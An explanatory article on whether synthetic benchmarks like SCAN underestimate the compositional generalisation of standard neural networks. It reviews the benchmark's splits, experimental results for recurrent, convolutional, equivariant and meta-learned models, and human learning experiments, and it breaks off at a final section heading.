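# Do synthetic benchmarks such as SCAN underestimate how well standard neural models generalise?

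## SCAN, inductive bias and the claim of underestimation

SCAN is a small artificial language that researchers use to test how well neural networks generalise to inputs absent from their training. Lake and Baroni (2018) introduced it in *Generalization without Systematicity* as a set of 20,910 short commands, such as "jump twice", each paired with the actions that carry it out. To train a network on SCAN, a researcher gives it some of the commands with their actions and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs match those actions. The researcher then tests the network on commands that were not in the training set.

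Lake and Baroni designed SCAN to test compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of parts and rules learned separately. For example, a person who learns a new verb, "to dax", can understand "dax twice" straight away. Standard networks scored close to zero on SCAN's hardest tests of this ability, and many researchers concluded that such networks lack something basic. Four years later, in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) argued that SCAN and similar benchmarks (shared datasets with a fixed way of scoring) underestimate how well standard networks generalise.

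### The language

SCAN is a simplified version of an earlier collection, the CommAI Navigation tasks, and its name reflects this. It has 13 input words: the verbs "walk", "look", "run" and "jump", the special verb "turn", the directions "left" and "right", the manner words "opposite" and "around", the repeaters "twice" and "thrice", and the connectives "and" and "after". Its outputs use six actions: WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, LTURN (turn left) and RTURN (turn right).

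Fixed rules turn a command into actions. Take "jump opposite left after walk around left":

1. "After" joins two commands and reverses their order, so "walk around left" comes first.
2. "Around left" means turning left and doing the action, four times over. That gives LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK.
3. "Opposite left" means turning left twice and then doing the action once. "Jump opposite left" is therefore LTURN LTURN JUMP.
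4. Written one after the other, the two pieces make a sequence of eleven actions.

These steps are the same for all four ordinary verbs. Replacing "jump" with "run" changes the last action to RUN and nothing else. "Turn" is the exception, since it always appears with a direction and has its own rules. For example, "turn around left" is just four left turns.

The grammar has no recursion (no phrase can contain another phrase of its own kind), so the language is finite and its size can be worked out by hand. The four ordinary verbs on their own make 4 phrases. Adding a direction to a verb or to "turn" makes 10 more, "opposite" makes another 10 and "around" another 10, for 34 in all. Each of these can stand alone or take "twice" or "thrice", which gives 102. A command is either one of the 102 or two of them joined by "and" or "after", so there are 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands. The longest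 commands have nine words, and the longest action sequence has 48 steps.

### The models and the score

The networks discussed here are sequence-to-sequence models, which read one string of symbols and write another. An encoder converts the command into lists of numbers, and a decoder uses those numbers to write the actions one at a time. Two designs recur in this literature. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the words in order and carries a running memory. A Transformer processes all the words together and uses attention to weigh how much each one matters to the others.

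A baseline model is a standard architecture of this sort with nothing added for compositional tasks. Most SCAN experiments train their models from scratch on the benchmark's training set alone, whereas a pretrained model has already been trained on large amounts of other text. Either way, the usual score is exact-match accuracy, the share of test items for which the whole output is correct, so getting ten of the eleven actions right in the example above would count as a failure.

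### The splits

A split is a division of a dataset into training and test examples. The choice of split matters most in SCAN's data because the 20,910 pairs stay the same and only the gap between training and test changes. Lake and Baroni defined the first four splits below, and Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) defined the other four in *Rearranging the Familiar*.

| Split | What appears only in the test set | Training commands | Test commands |
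|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A random fifth of all commands | 16,728 | 4,182 |
| Length | Commands that need 24 to 48 actions | 16,990 | 3,920 |
| Turn left | "Turn left" inside longer commands | 19,702 | 1,208 |
| Jump | "Jump" inside longer commands | 13,204 | 7,706 |
| Jump around right | "Jump around right", alone or in longer commands | 18,528 | 1,173 |
| Right | Any ordinary verb followed directly by "right" | 15,225 | 4,476 |
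| Opposite right | Any ordinary verb with "opposite right" | 15,225 | 4,476 |
| Around right | Any ordinary verb with "around right" | 15,225 | 4,476 |

These figures count each training command once. TensorFlow's catalogue entry for the dataset, *scan*, lists 14,670 training examples for the jump split because the published file repeats the one-word command "jump" until it makes up a tenth of the total. Loula and colleagues dropped the matching "turn" commands from their four splits, so those rows do not add up to 20,910. The catalogue also lists three "MCD" splits from 2020, each with 8,365 training and 1,045 test commands, based on a measure of how much the combinations in training and test differ.

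Most of the argument concerns the jump split, where "jump" has only one distinct training example, the verb on its own paired with JUMP. Here "jump" is the isolated verb, and "walk", "look" and "run", which also appear in longer training commands, are the example verbs. (Patel and colleagues say "primitives" rather than "verbs".) By the same arithmetic as above, each example verb occurs in 5,942 training commands longer than the verb itself, while "jump" occurs in none.

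Lexical generalisation means using a known word in a position where it never appeared in training. Structural generalisation means doing the same with a phrase structure, so a learner that has met "the cat on the mat" only after a verb would have to handle it before one. The jump split tests lexical generalisation, and SCAN's flat grammar allows only limited tests of structural generalisation. Loula and colleagues suggested that the jump split is arguably less a test of composition than of quickly learning a good internal representation for a new word. They designed their own splits in response. In the "around right" split, every word is thoroughly familiar and only the pairing of "around" with "right" is new.

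### Two rules that fit the same data

A training set alone never determines how a learner should generalise. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) illustrate this in *What They Do When in Doubt* by asking what f(4) is if f(3) is 6. The answer is 8 if f doubles its input, 7 if f adds three, and 6 if f always gives 6. For any other answer, there is also a function that fits the example. Answering 8 therefore requires a preference for doubling that does not come from the example.

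That preference is an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit its training data. Every learner needs one to answer new cases, because more data eliminates some rules but always leaves others that agree on everything so far and differ on the next item. In a neural network, the bias comes from several sources. *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* (Li, 2022) lists layered architecture, attention, added noise and the optimisation algorithm among the kinds of prior knowledge that designers build into networks without giving them explicit symbols. The network's size and random initial weights can also matter.

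The jump split sets up the same situation as the quiz. Here are two rules that fit its training set:

- The verb rule: "jump" is a verb like "walk", "look" and "run", and takes every modifier they take. "Jump twice" is JUMP JUMP.
- The stand-alone rule: "jump" is a complete command, a little like "hello" in English, and the modifiers apply only to the other verbs. The rule gives no proper reading for "jump twice". A learner following it might ignore "twice" and write JUMP.

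Both rules get all 13,204 training commands right. They disagree on all 7,706 test commands, where only the verb rule's outputs match SCAN's answer key. The training data cannot separate the two rules, so a high score has to come from a bias in the learner towards the verb rule. This is why researchers treat such a split as a test of inductive bias. A low score shows that the model did not learn the verb rule, but not whether it learned the stand-alone rule or something else, such as treating "jump twice" as if it were "walk twice".

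Lake and Baroni thought the training set gives enough evidence to prefer the verb rule. The modifiers appear there with many different verbs and phrases, and a learner that extracts the general rule, translate(x twice) = translate(x) translate(x), only needs to know what "jump" means to apply it. They argued that the training and test sets look much alike to a learner that uses such rules. The stand-alone rule also requires a more complex grammar, with a separate category for one word.

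The other side also has a case. A random sample of 13,204 SCAN commands would include nearly 4,900 containing "jump", so a learner that treats its training set as a fair sample has good reason to think that "jump" is peculiar. SCAN already has one verb with its own grammar, "turn", so a second would not be strange. Lake and Baroni partly conceded the point, writing that the setup "arguably is too opaque for a computational model", which could lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. The "turn left" split provides more evidence of this kind. "Turn left" occurs only alone in training, but LTURN appears in thousands of other outputs ("walk left" is LTURN WALK), so the data show how that action combines.

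### Where the debate comes from

The idea behind SCAN dates back thirty years before the benchmark, to *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), in which the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn criticised attempts to explain thought with networks of simple connected units. Their argument starts from systematicity, the property that anyone who can handle some combinations of known parts can also handle the others built by the same rules. Someone who had only memorised a phrase book might be able to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have such gaps, so anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John".

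Fodor and Pylyshyn explained that the two sentences have the same parts and the same form, so the grammar that yields one yields the other. They applied the same reasoning to thought. If anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, the mental representations of the two thoughts must share parts as well. A system that works on structured symbols has this property by default. In the kind of network they were criticising, the units standing for the two thoughts need not be structurally related, so a network could easily have one thought without the other. They concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thought, though a network might implement a symbol system.

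Fodor and Pylyshyn also anticipated the reply that one can build a network to be systematic. They granted that this is possible but held that it misses the point, because the theory would still have to explain why nature produces only systematic minds. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate this with a language of four sentences. A lookup table that lists all four behaves perfectly but does not explain why every speaker should have exactly those four.

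SCAN scores measure behaviour, so they bear unevenly on this older dispute. A model that fails the jump split shows the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn said networks permit, but one that passes shows only that a network can behave systematically, which they never denied. The dispute continues in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), subtitled "Still No Human-like Systematic Compositionality in Neural Networks". The narrower question of whether SCAN scores are fair to the networks can be answered without settling that dispute.

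### What "underestimate" could mean

Patel and colleagues agreed that a model "with the right inductive bias" should pass the jump split, but disputed that a near-zero score shows standard models lack that bias. They kept the single "jump" example and the original test set, and added more example verbs. Scores improved greatly, which they took as proof that baseline models have some of the required bias, though less than architectures designed for the task. On this view, a model with a weaker bias needs more evidence to learn the verb rule. They wrote that benchmarks such as SCAN need models with very strong biases and so "tend to underestimate the generalization abilities of baseline models".

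An underestimate is always an underestimate of something, and this sentence can raise three separate questions about a model. They need different evidence.

The question of what an architecture can learn from some training data is trivial unless the data is restricted, because anyone can put the test commands into the training set. Patel and colleagues restricted the data by keeping "jump" isolated. If a model then succeeds with more example verbs, the architecture can generalise in this way, and anyone who concluded otherwise from the original score underestimated it.

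If the question is what a model learns from SCAN's own training set, with its three example verbs, there is little room for an underestimate, because the jump split measures this directly. A near-zero score answers the question, provided that the experimenters trained the model competently. If people can extend a new verb after equally little evidence, it is reasonable to demand a strong inductive bias of a model that is supposed to learn as they do.

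Lake and Baroni suggested that missing systematicity helps to explain why networks need such large training sets, which implies that SCAN scores predict something about learning on other tasks. But Patel and colleagues varied the number of verbs a model learns from, which is three in SCAN and in the thousands in natural text. This difference is a reason to suspect that a low SCAN score is a poor guide to performance on real language. The suspicion could be wrong, and testing it requires comparing a model's SCAN score with the same model's performance on other tasks, such as translation or processing ordinary English, rather than running more experiments within SCAN.

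## Tests on fixed splits: where standard models failed

From 2018 to about 2020, researchers mainly used SCAN to compare models on fixed splits. The networks were small and trained only on SCAN, so these results describe the standard architectures of that period, not today's systems. Patel and colleagues later called some of these scores underestimates.

### Four experiments with recurrent networks

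Lake and Baroni tested three kinds of recurrent network, a type of network with a running memory: the simple recurrent network, the LSTM and the GRU (gated recurrent unit, a simpler variant of the LSTM). They tried each kind with and without attention, with one or two layers, in five sizes and with three levels of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce memorisation. They ran each of the resulting 180 architectures five times per experiment, from different random weights, with 100,000 training examples per run.

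Lake and Baroni reported scores for both the architecture that did best overall, a two-layer LSTM without attention, and the one that did best on each experiment. Choosing the best of 180 architectures after seeing the results biases the scores upward, which makes the low scores stronger evidence of failure. The networks had also learned their training data, with the overall best one getting more than 99.5% of its training commands right in the key experiments.

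On the random split, the best network scored 99.8%. Lake and Baroni then shrank the training set. Accuracy was about 5% with 1% of all commands (about 210), 54% with 2%, and about 93% with 4% (about 840). SCAN has only 102 phrases without "and" or "after", and nearly every command joins two of them, which makes the high accuracy from so few commands less surprising. Even in the 2% sample, every such phrase in the test set also occurred in training, eight times on average, so the network had to recombine phrases from its training data. Lake and Baroni still called this an important positive result because the combinations were new.

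The length split, whose test commands need at least 24 actions, was much harder. The best architecture for this split averaged 20.8%, and the best overall averaged 13.8%. The best overall network succeeded only on commands of eight or nine words, the longest in SCAN, because the longest outputs in training had always gone with the longest commands. "Jump around left thrice" did not fit that pattern, since it has four words but needs 24 actions. The networks also failed partly because they stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced them to produce the right number of actions, the 20.8% rose to 60.2%, but accuracy still fell from about 96% on commands needing 24 actions to 23% on those needing 48.

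The next test was the closest to the "dax" example. The best score was 90.3% on the turn left split and 1.2% on the jump split. The scores differ because LTURN appeared in the training answers to thousands of other commands, but JUMP appeared only in the answer to "jump" itself.

Even on the "turn left" split, where the networks succeeded, their errors were odd. In a typical run the overall best network made 45 errors, all on commands that joined a plain "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. It handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left", a mistake that no person who understood both phrases would make.

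On the jump split, a typical run of the same network got only two of 7,706 composed commands right, "jump and run opposite right" and "jump and walk around left thrice". In both, "jump" means the same as it does on its own. SCAN has 81 commands that consist of "jump and" followed by a phrase without "jump", and the network missed the other 79. It had therefore not consistently learned that "jump" is a complete command either.

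To explain the failure, Lake and Baroni compared the vectors (lists of numbers) that the encoder uses to represent commands. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. The nearest commands to "run" were "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65), but the nearest to "jump" were "run" (0.15) and "walk" (0.13). Similarly, "run twice" was close to "look twice" (0.72), whereas the closest command to "jump twice" was "walk and walk" (0.19). When the same architecture was trained on the random split, where "jump" behaves like any other verb, the nearest commands to "jump" were of the expected kind. So the network had learned what "twice" does to verbs like "run", but it represented "jump" so differently that it could not apply what it had learned.

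### Was the evidence too thin?

Lake and Baroni also tested the objection that one bare example is too little to show that "jump" is a verb like the others. They retrained the model that had done best on the jump split, adding composed "jump" commands to its training set. It got 38.3% of the remaining "jump" commands right with 8 added commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32.

Lake and Baroni still denied that the network was systematic. A learner that has extracted the general rules should need at most a hint that "jump" is a verb. Its score should then go from near zero to near 100% in one step. The network's accuracy rose gradually instead, and after 32 examples it still failed on more than one command in ten. They concluded that its generalisation was powerful but did not follow the all-or-nothing pattern of a rule, and therefore needed more examples.

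The gradual rise is good evidence against an all-or-nothing rule, but weaker evidence that the network had no preference for the verb rule. Thirty-two commands are about 0.4% of the composed "jump" commands in SCAN, and a network trained on only 210 random commands gets only about 5% right. To reach 88.4%, the network must have carried over most of what it had learned from "walk", "look" and "run". A weak preference for the verb rule, strengthened by a little evidence, would produce the same curve. The experiment cannot settle whether the network had such a preference, because "jump" is no longer an isolated verb once it appears in composed commands.

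In their last experiment, Lake and Baroni switched from SCAN to translation. They trained an LSTM with attention on 10,000 short English sentences and their French translations, plus 1,000 copies of "I am daxy", translated as "je suis daxiste". They then tested the invented word in eight new sentences, such as "he is daxy" and "you are not daxy". The network translated only one correctly. It got all eight right with "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions in training.

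This is the only one of the four experiments that uses real language, and in one respect it is easier for the network than SCAN. The eight sentence frames had appeared in training with 22 different predicates on average, compared with three example verbs in SCAN. But the result is based on one invented word, eight test sentences and a training set that is tiny for translation, and Lake and Baroni called it preliminary.

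### Familiar words in new combinations

Loula and colleagues tested Lake and Baroni's overall best LSTM on four splits of their own, in which every word is familiar, and averaged the results over five runs.

When only "jump around right" was missing from training, the network scored 98.43%. Its training included "jump" in many other commands and "around right" with the other three verbs. When a phrase was missing for every verb, the network scored only 23.49% on the right split, 47.62% on the opposite right split and 2.46% on the around right split. The difficulty was not just in producing longer outputs, because the right split's missing phrases are short. A network trained on "run left" and "run opposite right" could not reliably execute "run right".

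Loula and colleagues then asked how much help the network needed with "around right". They kept the test on "jump around right" and let one other verb, "look", appear with the phrase in training. This was enough for almost perfect scores, but only with many such commands. Accuracy was about 70% with 64 of them and peaked at 512. To Loula and colleagues, the network seemed to be slowly accumulating evidence about a specific pattern rather than assembling a general rule from "around" and "right".

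Lack of data is a weaker defence here than on the jump split, where one word had a single example, but it still has some force. Because the matching "turn" commands were also removed, "around" is always followed by "left" in this training set, so a learner that treats "around left" as one fixed expression makes no mistakes in training. The reason to treat the two words separately is the symmetry between "left" and "right" in the rest of the language, which the network did not use.

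The exact scores also depend on the experimenter's set-up. Auersperger and Pecina (2021), in *Solving SCAN Tasks with Data Augmentation and Input Embeddings*, trained their own LSTM with attention 25 times on each of the same splits. It averaged 49.55% on turn left, compared with 90.3% for Lake and Baroni's best network, and 0.04% on opposite right, compared with the 47.62% Loula and colleagues had found. Scores on the two hardest splits, jump and around right, were near zero in both the earlier experiments and theirs.

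### A standard network that did better

Convolutional networks, another standard architecture, have no running memory, unlike recurrent networks. Each layer combines the items inside a small sliding window, and stacking layers lets the network take in longer stretches. Dessì and Baroni (2019), in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, trained a convolutional network designed for translation on SCAN without modifying it. It scored 69.2% on the jump split and 56.7% on the around right split, compared with 1.2% and 2.5% for an LSTM. The best GRU result on the jump split at the time was 12.5%.

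The network's errors were spread about evenly over the command words. This contradicted Dessì and Baroni's first guess, that it had learned some of the rules and missed others, for example "twice" but not "thrice", in which case the errors should have clustered on particular words. Many pairs of commands that differed only in one verb had opposite outcomes. For example, the network executed "jump left after walk" correctly but not "jump left after run", and "run around right" but not "walk around right". On the length split it scored close to 0%, because the position markers it had learned did not extend beyond the lengths in training.

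It is only partly clear why convolution helped. Dessì and Baroni suspected that wide windows push a network towards learning templates, and on the jump split the widest windows did best and the narrowest worst. On the around right split, however, the best decoder had the narrowest window, which they could not explain. In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) saw the repeated, layered use of local windows as a built-in bias towards compositional representations.

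This result matters for the claim of underestimation because the convolutional network is a baseline model and learned from SCAN's original training set. The near-zero scores on the jump split therefore came from recurrent networks and do not hold for standard architectures in general. However, the 69.2% is the best of roughly 2,500 configurations, and the network had about four times as many adjustable weights as Lake and Baroni's LSTM. One configuration that did well on all the splits still reached 60.67%. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) had argued in *Jump to better conclusions* that SCAN favours simple models, which raises the separate question of what a good score on it shows.

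### Measuring how new the combinations are

Each SCAN split depends on somebody's intuition about what makes a test compositional, such as a missing verb, a missing phrase or a longer output. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019), Keysers, Schärli and colleagues wanted a measure that applies to any dataset generated by rules. They called the basic elements of an example its atoms and the ways of combining them its compounds. They argued that a good test keeps the frequencies of atoms similar in training and test while making the frequencies of compounds as different as possible.

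Suppose the training set consists of "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test set of "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?". Each verb, name and question pattern occurs once in each set, but the test set pairs each question pattern with a verb it didn't appear with in training. For example, "who" appears with "directed" in training and with "produced" in the test.

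Compound divergence puts a number on this. For each compound, let p be its share of all compounds in the training set and q its share in the test set. The divergence is

1 − Σ p^0.1 × q^0.9,

where the sum runs over all compounds. If the two sets have identical shares, the sum is 1 and the divergence is 0. In the example, counting only the pairings of pattern and verb as compounds, each has a share of one half on one side and zero on the other. Every term is then zero, and the divergence is 1, the maximum. Keysers and colleagues measured the atoms with the same formula but with both exponents set to 0.5.

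The uneven exponents make the measure depend much more on whether a compound occurs in training than on how often. A compound that makes up half of the test set and half of the training set contributes 0.5 to the sum. If its share of the training set falls to 1%, it still contributes 0.34. With exponents of 0.5, it would contribute only 0.07. In the real calculation, the atoms are the rules that generate an example, the compounds are combinations of rule applications, and a weighting avoids counting overlapping compounds twice.

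To apply the measure, Keysers and colleagues built CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), a set of 239,357 English questions about films, companies and people. The model has to translate each question into a formal query for Freebase, a database of facts. A program generated the questions from 443 rules, compared with 38 for SCAN, so CFQ is closer to ordinary English but still synthetic. A typical question asks which costume designer of one film married the cinematographer of another.

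A search procedure then divided the questions into training and test sets, adding one example at a time to make compound divergence as high as possible while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. This produced the maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits, three for CFQ and three for SCAN. Their compound divergence is about 0.7, compared with close to zero for a random split. Keysers and colleagues trained three standard architectures on them, including the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly.

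| Model | CFQ, random split | CFQ, MCD splits | SCAN, random split | SCAN, MCD splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

They also made splits with intermediate levels of divergence and found that accuracy fell steadily as divergence rose. On CFQ, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, while differences in length accounted for only 11% to 22%. The most common error on the first MCD split was to drop part of the question. When asked which female Spanish film producer was somebody's spouse, the best system left "female" out of its query.

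CFQ rules out one explanation of the earlier failures, that models had to learn a word from a single example. Its training sets had about 96,000 questions, and every atom was about as common in training as in the test. However, the low scores come from splits that a search procedure had made as hard as it could by this one measure of divergence. On SCAN, the same three models stayed close to 100% accuracy up to a divergence of about 0.2.

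Keysers and colleagues were also stricter than their predecessors about tuning. They chose each model's settings on a random split of CFQ and used those settings everywhere, including on SCAN. They argued that tuning on examples like those in the test would leak information about the test and measure how well an architecture can be fitted to one particular kind of novelty. As a result, the scores underestimate what each architecture could do with better settings.

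### Building the answer in

While standard models failed, other researchers designed networks that would pass. The clearest case comes from Gordon, Lopez-Paz and colleagues, a team that included Baroni, in *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language* (2020). Their idea was to make the verbs interchangeable by construction. White and Cotterell (2022), in *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment*, give a plain account of how this works:

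1. The designer lists the words that play the same role: "walk", "look", "run" and "jump" in the commands, and WALK, LOOK, RUN and JUMP, in the same order, in the outputs.
2. The designer defines a rotation of the list. One step replaces "walk" with "look", "look" with "run", "run" with "jump" and "jump" with "walk", and does the same to the actions. All other words stay put. Counting the one that changes nothing, there are four rotations.
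3. An ordinary network stores a separate list of numbers for each word. Here the four verbs share the same four lists and differ only in their order. If "walk" has them in the order A, B, C, D, then "jump" has B, C, D, A.
4. Every later layer handles the four places in the same way, so rotating the verbs in a command rotates the network's internal numbers and changes nothing else. The last layer turns the rotation back into a choice of action.

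The resulting network is equivariant, meaning that if f is the network and g is a rotation, then f(g(x)) = g(f(x)) for every command x. Rotating the verbs in the input rotates the actions in the output. Whatever its weights, the network assigns JUMP JUMP given "jump twice" the same probability as WALK WALK given "walk twice", so each training step on "walk twice" is also a training step on "jump twice".

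Applying the four rotations to any composed command that contains "jump" gives at least two commands without it, and the training set for the jump split contains every SCAN command without "jump". For this network, each of the 7,706 test commands is therefore equivalent to a training command. The network scored 99.1%. For the around right split, Gordon and colleagues made "left" and "right" interchangeable instead and reached 92.0%.

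White and Cotterell improved on this. A rotation moves all the verbs in a command together, so training on "walk after run" covers only 4 of the 16 commands of that form. Their network replaces each word with the name of its class, uses only those names to choose which input word the next action should come from, and then translates that word. The network learned to treat all 16 commands alike, and it scored 100% on both the jump and around right splits. It scored 28.5% on the length split, because swapping words does not prepare a network for longer outputs.

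The network that scored 1.2% therefore had to infer from one example that "jump" is a verb, whereas the designer of the network that scored 99.1% had supplied that information. The comparison confirms that the jump split requires only the verb rule. It doesn't show how a network could get such a rule when nobody can list the word classes in advance. White and Cotterell named the need for such a list as the main obstacle to using the method outside artificial data.

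Other designs supplied less. *Compositional generalization by factorizing alignment and translation* (Russin, Jo and colleagues, 2020) separated choosing which input word to translate from translating it. CGPS, a 2019 network by Li, Zhao and colleagues, uses a similar separation, and Lake trained a network on many versions of SCAN in which the verbs had swapped meanings. *Compositional Generalization by Learning Analytical Expressions* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2020) introduced LANE, which repeatedly finds a phrase it can translate, such as "walk twice", stores the result and replaces the phrase with a variable. The table gives mean accuracy, except that the jump figure for Russin and colleagues is the median of 25 runs, whose mean was 78.4%. A dash marks a missing score.

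| Model | Jump | Around right | Length | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.2% | 2.5% | 13.8% | 6.1% |
| Convolutional network | 69.2% | 56.7% | 0.0% | – |
| Russin and colleagues | 91.0% | 28.9% | 15.2% | – |
| CGPS | 98.8% | 83.2% | 20.3% | 1.2% |
| Gordon and colleagues | 99.1% | 92.0% | 15.9% | – |
| White and Cotterell | 100.0% | 100.0% | 28.5% | – |
| LANE | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

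CGPS nearly solves the jump split but does no better than a plain Transformer on the MCD splits, so a bias that suits one kind of novelty need not help with another. LANE passes every test in the table, and Liu and colleagues stressed that it uses no extra data and no hand-made word classes. But its design already contains variables and functions that apply to them, and its training rewards it for using them. Without that reward it scored 0% on the around right split. It also learned nothing unless it trained on short commands before long ones.

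Auersperger and Pecina doubted that most of these successes had much to do with composition. They had reached 98.9% or more on all six splits that hold out a word or phrase, by adding 75 invented verbs or directions to the training set and changing the attention mechanism. But they thought a network could pass these splits by finding the right input word and replacing it with its action. This works for words like "jump" and "right", which have counterparts in the output, but not for "around" and "twice", which determine how other actions are arranged. So they held out every command containing "around left twice" or "around right twice". On this new split, a standard LSTM scored 10.05%, their modified network 8.78%, and the modified network with 100 invented directions 5.53%.

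## Experiments with people

A low SCAN score counts against a network only if a good learner would do better with the same data. The usual argument is that people would, and Lake and Baroni's "dax" example relies on it. Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, pointed out that such arguments had rested mostly on thought experiments, which may hide how much knowing English helps people. Anyone who imagines interpreting "dax twice" already knows what "twice" does, whereas a network trained on SCAN has to learn it. Lake, Linzen and Baroni therefore gave people a SCAN-like language with no English words.

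### The coloured-circles task

The language has seven invented words, and the answers are rows of coloured circles. Patel and colleagues, who call the task Colors, later tried adding words to it as they had to SCAN. In one version "dax" is red, "wif" green, "lug" blue and "zup" yellow. The other three words are functions:

- "Fep" repeats the circle before it three times, so "dax fep" is red red red.
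- "Blicket" puts the circle after it between two copies of the circle before it, so "wif blicket dax" is green red green.
- "Kiki" reverses the order of whatever stands on either side, so "dax kiki lug" is blue red and "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue green red green.

Participants studied 14 items: the four colour words alone, two demonstrations of each function, and four longer items that combine functions. They then answered ten test items, all containing "zup", a word they had seen only on its own. "Zup" is the counterpart of "jump" in SCAN's jump split, but participants had far fewer examples of the functions than models trained on SCAN. The study items stayed on the screen, so participants did not have to memorise them.

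Lake and colleagues recruited 30 people online and excluded five who missed at least two attention checks. The other 25 got 84.3% of the single-function items right and 76.0% of the combined ones. *Human-like compositional generalization through meta-learning* reports that accuracy on individual items ranged from 65% to 88%. Participants got 72.5% right on the two items that needed six circles, although no study item had needed more than four.

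These figures also exclude 13% of the remaining data, the answers from any stage in which a participant had failed to reproduce the study items. With no exclusions at all, accuracy was 72.0%. Lake and colleagues trained LSTMs, including the architecture that had done best overall on SCAN, on the same 14 items, and none averaged more than 2.5% on the test. The gap is large either way, and leaving out people who hadn't learned the examples is reasonable in a comparison with networks that had learned theirs.

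The LSTM result is less informative than it looks, because 14 examples are very few for a network that starts from random weights. A specialised design can do much better than the LSTM. *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (2019), which introduced the CGPS network, reported that the network beat people's score of 82.8% on one part of the task.

### What people assume beforehand

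People's mistakes followed patterns. In 24.4% of all errors, people treated every word as standing for exactly one circle, as if "fep" were another colour. In 23.3% of the errors on items with "kiki", they joined the two sides without reversing them.

Lake and colleagues suspected that these errors came from assumptions people bring to the task, and ran two more experiments to measure those assumptions. In the first, participants answered questions that the examples left open. When "dax" meant red and only red and blue circles were available, 18 of 22 people answered "zup" with a single blue circle. They assumed that a new word has a new meaning, though they relied on this less when more colours were available or when other examples contradicted it. In the second experiment, 29 people guessed the meanings of seven instructions without seeing any examples. Seventeen gave each word its own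 colour and kept the circles in the order of the words.

These assumptions are inductive biases, and they mostly suit the tests. Lake and colleagues noted that the biases fit most of the word meanings in both this task and SCAN, although neither was designed with them in mind. A learner who expects each word to have one constant meaning already favours the verb rule for "jump". So the human results show that people find the generalisation natural, but not that the 14 items are enough for any good learner.

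### Practice on many small languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, asked whether a standard network could acquire such biases through practice. They used meta-learning, which trains a network on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning from new ones. Their version, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), trains an ordinary Transformer with about 1.4 million weights on 100,000 problems called episodes. One episode works like this:

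1. A program invents a grammar at random, giving four words a colour and three words a function. In one such grammar, "lug" takes a word u before it and a phrase x after it, and the answer is x u x u u.
2. The program writes study examples that follow the grammar. If "tufa" is purple and "dax" is red, one example could be "tufa lug dax", paired with red purple red purple purple.
3. The network receives all the study examples and a new query, such as "dax lug tufa", as one long string. It has to write purple red purple red red.
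4. The training procedure compares the network's answer with the target and adjusts the weights.
5. The next episode has a different grammar, in which "lug" may be a colour. Remembering its old meaning is no use, so the network has to work out the meanings from the study examples each time.

Lake and Baroni then froze the weights and gave the network the 14 study items from the human experiment, followed by the test items. They had kept the grammar behind these items out of the training episodes, along with any copies that differed only in which word or colour went with which rule.

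| Learner | Accuracy on the ten test items |
|---|---|
| People, after exclusions | 80.7% |
| LSTM trained on the 14 study items | at most 2.5% |
| Transformer trained on the 14 study items | 0% |
| Transformer after MLC, answers sampled at random from its predictions | 82.4% |
| Transformer after MLC, most likely answers | 100% |

The match between 82.4% and 80.7% is mostly by design. Lake and Baroni replaced the correct target with one that imitated human errors in a fifth of the training queries, a fraction they chose to fit the human score. The 100% score is more informative, although it comes from the most systematic of ten runs. The Transformer in the third row had the same architecture but no practice on other grammars, and it failed in all ten runs even though Lake and Baroni used the test items to select its best checkpoint.

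They also applied MLC to SCAN and to COGS, a 2020 benchmark in which models translate English sentences into logical formulas. On SCAN, accuracy rose from 0.73% for an ordinarily trained Transformer to 99.78% on the jump split, from 48.87% to 99.96% on the around right split, and from 0% to 99.94% on the opposite right split. On the parts of COGS that test lexical generalisation, it rose from 93.92% to 99.13%.

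The SCAN episodes came from the benchmark's own training commands, but in 95% of episodes a program randomly swapped "jump", "run", "walk", "look", "left" and "right" with one another, and did the same with the actions. This puts "jump" into long commands that originally contained "walk" or "run". It also gives the network information about which words are interchangeable, much as Gordon and colleagues did by building the verb class into their architecture. Lake and Baroni argue, in a defence they made for COGS, that a learner could plausibly pick up such broad word classes from the way words are distributed in sentences.

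The trained network still scored 0% on SCAN's length split and on the three kinds of COGS sentence that need structural generalisation. In the coloured-circles task, however, it got 77.8% of the items longer than any it had studied right. Lake and Baroni concluded that MLC works when a new episode resembles the practice episodes, even if the test items within it are new, and fails when it does not.

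### How systematic is the trained network?

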